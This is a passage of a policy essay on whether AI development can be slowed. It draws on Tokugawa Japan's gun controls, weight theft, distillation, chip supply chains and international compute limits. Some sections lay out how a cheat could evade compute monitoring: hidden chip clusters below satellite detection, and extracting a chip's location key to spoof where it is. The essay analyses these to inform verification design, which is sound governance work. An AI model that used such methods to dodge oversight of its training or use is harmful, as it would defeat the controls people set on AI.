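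Giving up a technology is also easier when there is a good substitute. A country that gives up new nuclear plants can get the same electricity from coal or gas, so the only losses are the difference in cost and the deaths from pollution. A company that gives up AI can hire people instead, but for some work they would be far slower or more expensive, and they could not match an AI that had become better than any expert.

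Heninger's cases are least like AI when it comes to rivalry between countries. France did not threaten Italy by building more reactors after Italy banned nuclear power, and no government fears losing a war because its enemy runs riskier vaccine trials. AI, by contrast, could directly affect the balance of power. His point about innovative clusters is also less reassuring because China already has strong AI laboratories, and American rules would slow only the American cluster.

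AI Impacts also asks how much failure the world could tolerate. Two badly run nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so regulation that stops most such plants removes most of the danger. But if a single powerful AI system could threaten everyone, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

Nuclear power does support a more limited conclusion, that regulators can stop a profitable industry from growing if the public fears it. This is partly because officials take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Such a system stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding, though the old plants went on running. A government that wanted to keep existing AI and slow the next generation would be aiming for something similar.

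### Limiting only the most capable systems

A rule might restrict only AI systems above some level of ability, or the computing power used to train them. Sakai's gunsmiths worked under a rule of this kind, which restricted large guns more than small ones.

Recent proposals mostly take this form. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would take over building better AI systems. Companies could still sell chatbots and coding assistants under such a limit.

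This would sacrifice far less, because companies could go on selling the models they have and people could keep finding new uses for them. In the version of Grace's model above, it is like cutting the civilian benefit at stake from 5 to 1. Two rivals would then prefer mutual restraint if they saw any risk of disaster, rather than only if they saw a risk above 27 per cent.

A narrow limit largely answers the objection about ordinary economic uses, but it hardly reduces the temptation to cheat. A player would still gain by building alone whenever the risk was below 48 per cent, compared with 56 per cent before. The most capable systems are also the ones most likely to give a country a military lead, or a company a lead over its competitors.

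The limit would also mean giving up more over time, because as the gap between permitted models and possible ones widened, the forgone cures or inventions would become more valuable. A company might lose little by obeying at first, but ten years later it might be turning down a fortune, much like a Fujian merchant who obeyed the Ming ban on private sea trade.

Someone also has to decide when a model has reached the limit, and a company that would then have to stop has a reason to say the model hasn't. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own arguments for changing its policy was that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy also has a less sensitive threshold for AI research. The old rules set one at a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new one applies only when a model could compress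 two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Whatever its merits, the change shows how easily a developer can move a threshold it set for itself. An outside regulator would have less reason to move it, but would still face lobbying from companies that wanted it higher.

### A danger that rivals share

Rivals may still hold back because they fear the same disaster, as the players in Grace's model do when the risk is high enough. Neither Dafoe's theory nor Milner and Solstad's model rules this out, because both explain why states adopt technologies that make them stronger, and a system likely to destroy its owner doesn't make its owner stronger.

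A shared fear helps more when it is stronger. With a civilian benefit of 5, both players in Grace's model would like a mutual ban once the risk passes 27 per cent. Between 27 and 56 per cent, each would still gain by breaking the ban, so they would need inspections and penalties. From 56 to 93 per cent, each would want to hold back if the other did, and would build only for fear that the other was building, so they would mainly need reassurance. Above 93 per cent, each would hold back whatever the other did.

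Few governments act as though they think the risk is anywhere near that high. Some company leaders have asked for limits, and Lotz reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails in November 2026. But OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, are both American, and a law that bound only them would not restrain their Chinese competitors.

Rivals may also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and he rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed, as in a roll of the dice. That is plausible, but it gives each developer a reason to think its own project safer than everyone else's. Anthropic argued along these lines in February, saying that if a careful company stopped, it would leave AI development to careless ones. A government could reason the same way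 about a foreign rival, and the more it feared AI, the more determined it might be to build it first.

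## Copying, control points and speed

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop developing more powerful AI, they would need a way to hold each other, and everyone else, to the agreement. The shogunate enforced its gun rules through the gunsmiths. They were a control point, which is a scarce site, input or group of people that a technology depends on and that a state can use to limit it. There is no comparable control point for copying a finished AI model, but training a leading model, and running it for many users, takes chips that very few companies can make.

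### What it takes to make a copy

Every matchlock took iron, a smith and a lot of work, and was useless without powder. The design was also hard to copy. By the traditional account, the swordsmith who copied the first Portuguese guns could not close the rear of the barrel until a foreign smith showed him how, about a year later. A ruler who controlled smiths and powder could therefore limit guns long after they were widely known.

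Copying a model's weights takes no skill. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it in a little over two hours. The owner still has the original after someone takes a copy.

Running the copy is harder than making it. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 and the usual yardstick for AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding a trillion-weight model in memory takes at least thirteen of them. A small company could afford that, but serving millions of customers takes many thousands. Weights are like a gun that anyone could copy for free but that needed expensive powder to fire.

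### Published weights

The easiest way to get a model's weights is to download them from a developer who has published them. How much this matters for a slowdown depends on how far published models trail the ones that companies keep private.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

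Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months for the period since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in October for cybersecurity, which worries governments more than most skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

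Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are secret. One likely reason is that public questions, or very similar ones, get into the training data. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real lag even longer.

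If a company withdraws a dangerous model, anyone will probably be able to download something similar within three to ten months. After that, no government can recall the copies. Fully renouncing today's open models is therefore nearly impossible. The next generation would be easier to stop, because nobody has those weights yet.

### Theft

Stealing a model's weights could eliminate the lag. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. Companies now guard their leading models much more closely, and Anthropic recently delayed training to improve security.

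The lord of Sendai had more trouble stealing the Kunitomo smiths' methods than a thief would have stealing an AI model's weights, because his craftsmen had to learn a trade. Once they had learned it, he could make as many guns as he could pay for. Someone who steals weights gets a finished model but not the ability to make its successor, which would still take researchers, data and chips. Theft is therefore a serious problem for containing an existing model but a smaller one for halting new training, provided the thief cannot get the chips to carry on.

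### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model, usually a smaller one, on answers or demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

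Japanese smiths also learned from a finished product, but they could take the gun apart, whereas someone distilling an AI model sees only its answers. As Reuters points out, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model still needs computing power.

Distillation is hard to prevent because it uses a model's answers, which are what the company sells. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, but distillation is not illegal and developers everywhere do it. In September 2026 American authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had moved from universities into ordinary industry. But the cases it describes in detail are fairly small, so they are better evidence that distillation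 is common than that it explains the success of China's leading models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models.

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own version.

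Whether an American pause would also slow China depends on who is right. If Washington is right, Chinese developers rely on American models for much of their progress, so they would slow down once they had learned what they could from the models already on sale. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation leaves a developer dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the two insiders are right, Chinese companies could keep advancing without American models and take the lead. An American official who blames distillation for China's progress therefore has a weaker case that a pause would give China the lead, though I haven't seen one acknowledge this.

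### The gunsmiths and the chipmakers

Fewer companies make AI chips than there were families making guns at Nagahama. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

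| | Guns from Nagahama | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the control point | One government, with a magistrate on the spot | A few companies in several countries |
| Other suppliers | Sakai, Sendai and village smiths | Mainly Chinese chipmakers, which are less advanced |
| What officials can count | Orders, which smiths reported in advance | Chips made, and the owners of most of them |
| What leaks | Gunmaking skill and unregistered guns | Finished computers and remote access to them |

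The shogunate held its control point alone. No government has such authority over the whole chip industry, and an international halt would need at least the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cooperate. None of the companies that Koopmanschap and Barten list is based in China. That makes it easier for other countries to deny China chips, but it also gives China a reason to distrust any agreement that depends on them.

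Nagahama's weakness as a control point was that Sakai made far more guns. Leading AI chips have no such rival source so far. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for these chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. China's chip industry is the most likely future rival, and American export controls give China a strong incentive to expand it.

Chips are also easier to count than Tokugawa guns were. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million or so, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI has traced just 15 per cent of the chips to specific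 buildings, although it looked only for large and conspicuous ones.

The worst leaks occur after the chips have left the factory. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain his company's chips. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he called the supply chain "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced chips were reaching China this way. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

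*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that American lawmakers are particularly worried that Chinese companies may buy restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use chips in another country over the internet. In the second case the chips never enter China, so even a perfect record of every chip's location would not show who was using it. The shogunate did not have this problem, because a person had to be with a gun to fire it.

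These reports don't show how many chips have been smuggled. They also concern a rule that the United States imposed on China, whose government has no reason to help enforce it. If China had agreed to a halt, its police might stop some of the smuggling, but anyone who wanted to cheat could still use the same resellers and shipping routes.

### A halt that relies on counting chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out how such a halt might work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They think the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught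 up. A joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition, that any state that doesn't join face pressure from it, and that the halt last for decades if necessary.

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory.

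People could keep using existing AI. Sixteen H100s can run a trillion-weight model, so even the owner of an unmonitored cluster could keep using open models they had downloaded. But the limit on training is strict. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 66 times the limit.

How well the limit would hold depends on how many chips a cheat could hide. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose that it manages half of that during training. The time a hidden cluster needs is then

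time = operations ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10¹⁴ per second).

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to match GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 260 years |
| 100 | 8 months | 42 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a site governments could find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. In the one study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every site above ten megawatts and missed every site below. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a twelve-metre container. All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret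 sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though intelligence agencies may have detection methods unknown to the two researchers.

Together with the table, this means satellites would probably miss a cluster that could break the limit within a month, though the same cluster would take years to repeat GPT-5's training. The proposal's low limit gives inspectors some margin, because a cheat who reaches double the limit is still far behind the models already in use. But it also means a violation can be small enough to overlook, so inspectors would have to depend on sales records, informers and surprise visits.

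Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first. They are more hopeful about tracking new chips and monitoring known ones, because in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of factories or cut the power to a monitored site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to check that a chip has stayed where it should be. Inspectors can visit it, or the chip can report its location using a secret key stored inside it. But anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and both methods require a secure supply chain.

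### When training gets cheaper

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold every year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A capability that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 120 after four, assuming the same length of training. Within about four years, a project large enough for satellites to spot would fit in a container or two. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

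Hidden chips wear out, which helps enforcement a little. But even if a cheat lost a fifth of his chips each year, the threefold annual gain in efficiency would let him do 2.4 times as much as the year before with the rest.

The shogunate never had to deal with this. A matchlock took much the same iron and labour in 1800 as in 1650, because nobody in Japan was competing to find a cheaper way of arming soldiers. Some guns got past the shogunate's control point, but no invention made it obsolete until foreigners arrived with better guns.

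Scher and colleagues want to achieve by law what peace achieved in Japan, by banning research that would make training more efficient or cheating harder to detect. They are "not excited" about this and say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider the ban practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations by colleagues. The shogunate had similar rules for the Nagahama smiths, but the lord of Sendai still learned the smiths' methods.

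Algorithms are harder to guard than gunmaking, because a smith's skill took years of practice, while a researcher can explain a good idea in an afternoon. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, so watching the human researchers will reveal less of it. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a system that can automate much of this research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

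Efficiency gains weaken chip controls more the longer a halt lasts. During a six-month pause, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 1.7, and inspectors could allow for that by setting the limit a little lower. Over ten years at the same pace, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000, and ordinary home computers would become dangerous. A short pause could therefore rely on chip controls alone, but a halt lasting decades would also need an effective ban on research.

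### Sixty-four years and four

By the usual account, the Portuguese brought guns to Japan in 1543, though some historians think traders and pirates had brought them from Southeast Asia earlier. By 1545 smiths were making guns at Negoro, Sakai and Kunitomo, and in 1550 one lord ordered 500. Guns were still rare enough in 1552 that a shogun gave a powerful lord a single one to win his loyalty. By the invasion of Korea in the 1590s, gunners made up about 30 per cent of Japanese forces. The order concentrating gunmaking at Nagahama came in 1607, 64 years after the Portuguese landed.

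OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. More than a billion people now use AI, and so do a quarter of American businesses, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

| Time since the start | Guns in Japan (from 1543) | AI (from November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | | About 100 million people use ChatGPT |
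| 2 years | Smiths work in three centres | |
| 4 years | | A quarter of US businesses use AI |
| About 50 years | Gunners are 30 per cent of the army | |
| 64 years | The shogunate restricts gunmaking | |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because a business counts as a user even if it uses AI very little, whereas a gunner's whole job was to fire his gun. Software companies can also add millions of customers without making a physical product for each one. Still, AI has spread much faster than guns did, and a government that took 64 years to respond would be far too late.

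The 64-year delay before Japan restricted gunmaking mainly reflects how long the civil wars lasted. For most of that time no government could make the whole country obey it. Tokugawa Ieyasu won control in 1600 and restricted gunmaking seven years later. American officials have moved faster with AI chips, restricting exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. A worldwide halt would need a government or an agreement that can bind everyone, and none exists, just as none existed in Japan during the civil wars.

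### Use and capability

The number of people using AI is also a poor guide to how urgent a slowdown is. Most proposals would leave current models in use and stop companies from training better ones, so the urgency depends more on how fast the best models improve.

That speed seems to be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent eleven weeks on the study. Its staff looked at internal results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and they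 tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers to speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, but that the acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included. If so, a regulator who judges progress by the products on sale will notice the acceleration late.

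A government can still cap the next generation of models, even with a billion people using the current ones. But if the cap comes after someone has trained a dangerous system, officials have to control every copy of it, and judging by how far downloadable models lag now, the public may be able to download an equivalent within months. A slowdown therefore has to take effect before such a system is trained. If progress is twice as fast as before, as much would occur in two years of negotiation as used to occur in four.

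The shogunate could act late because the matchlock of 1607 was much like the one that had arrived in 1543. A modern government might try to slow AI progress itself before it had a full agreement on chips. If METR's figures are right, AI assistance accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, so keeping AI out of AI research would cut the pace from 2 times the earlier rate to about 1.2 times. To check that, inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing rather than just count them, and companies already consider much of this information too sensitive to publish.
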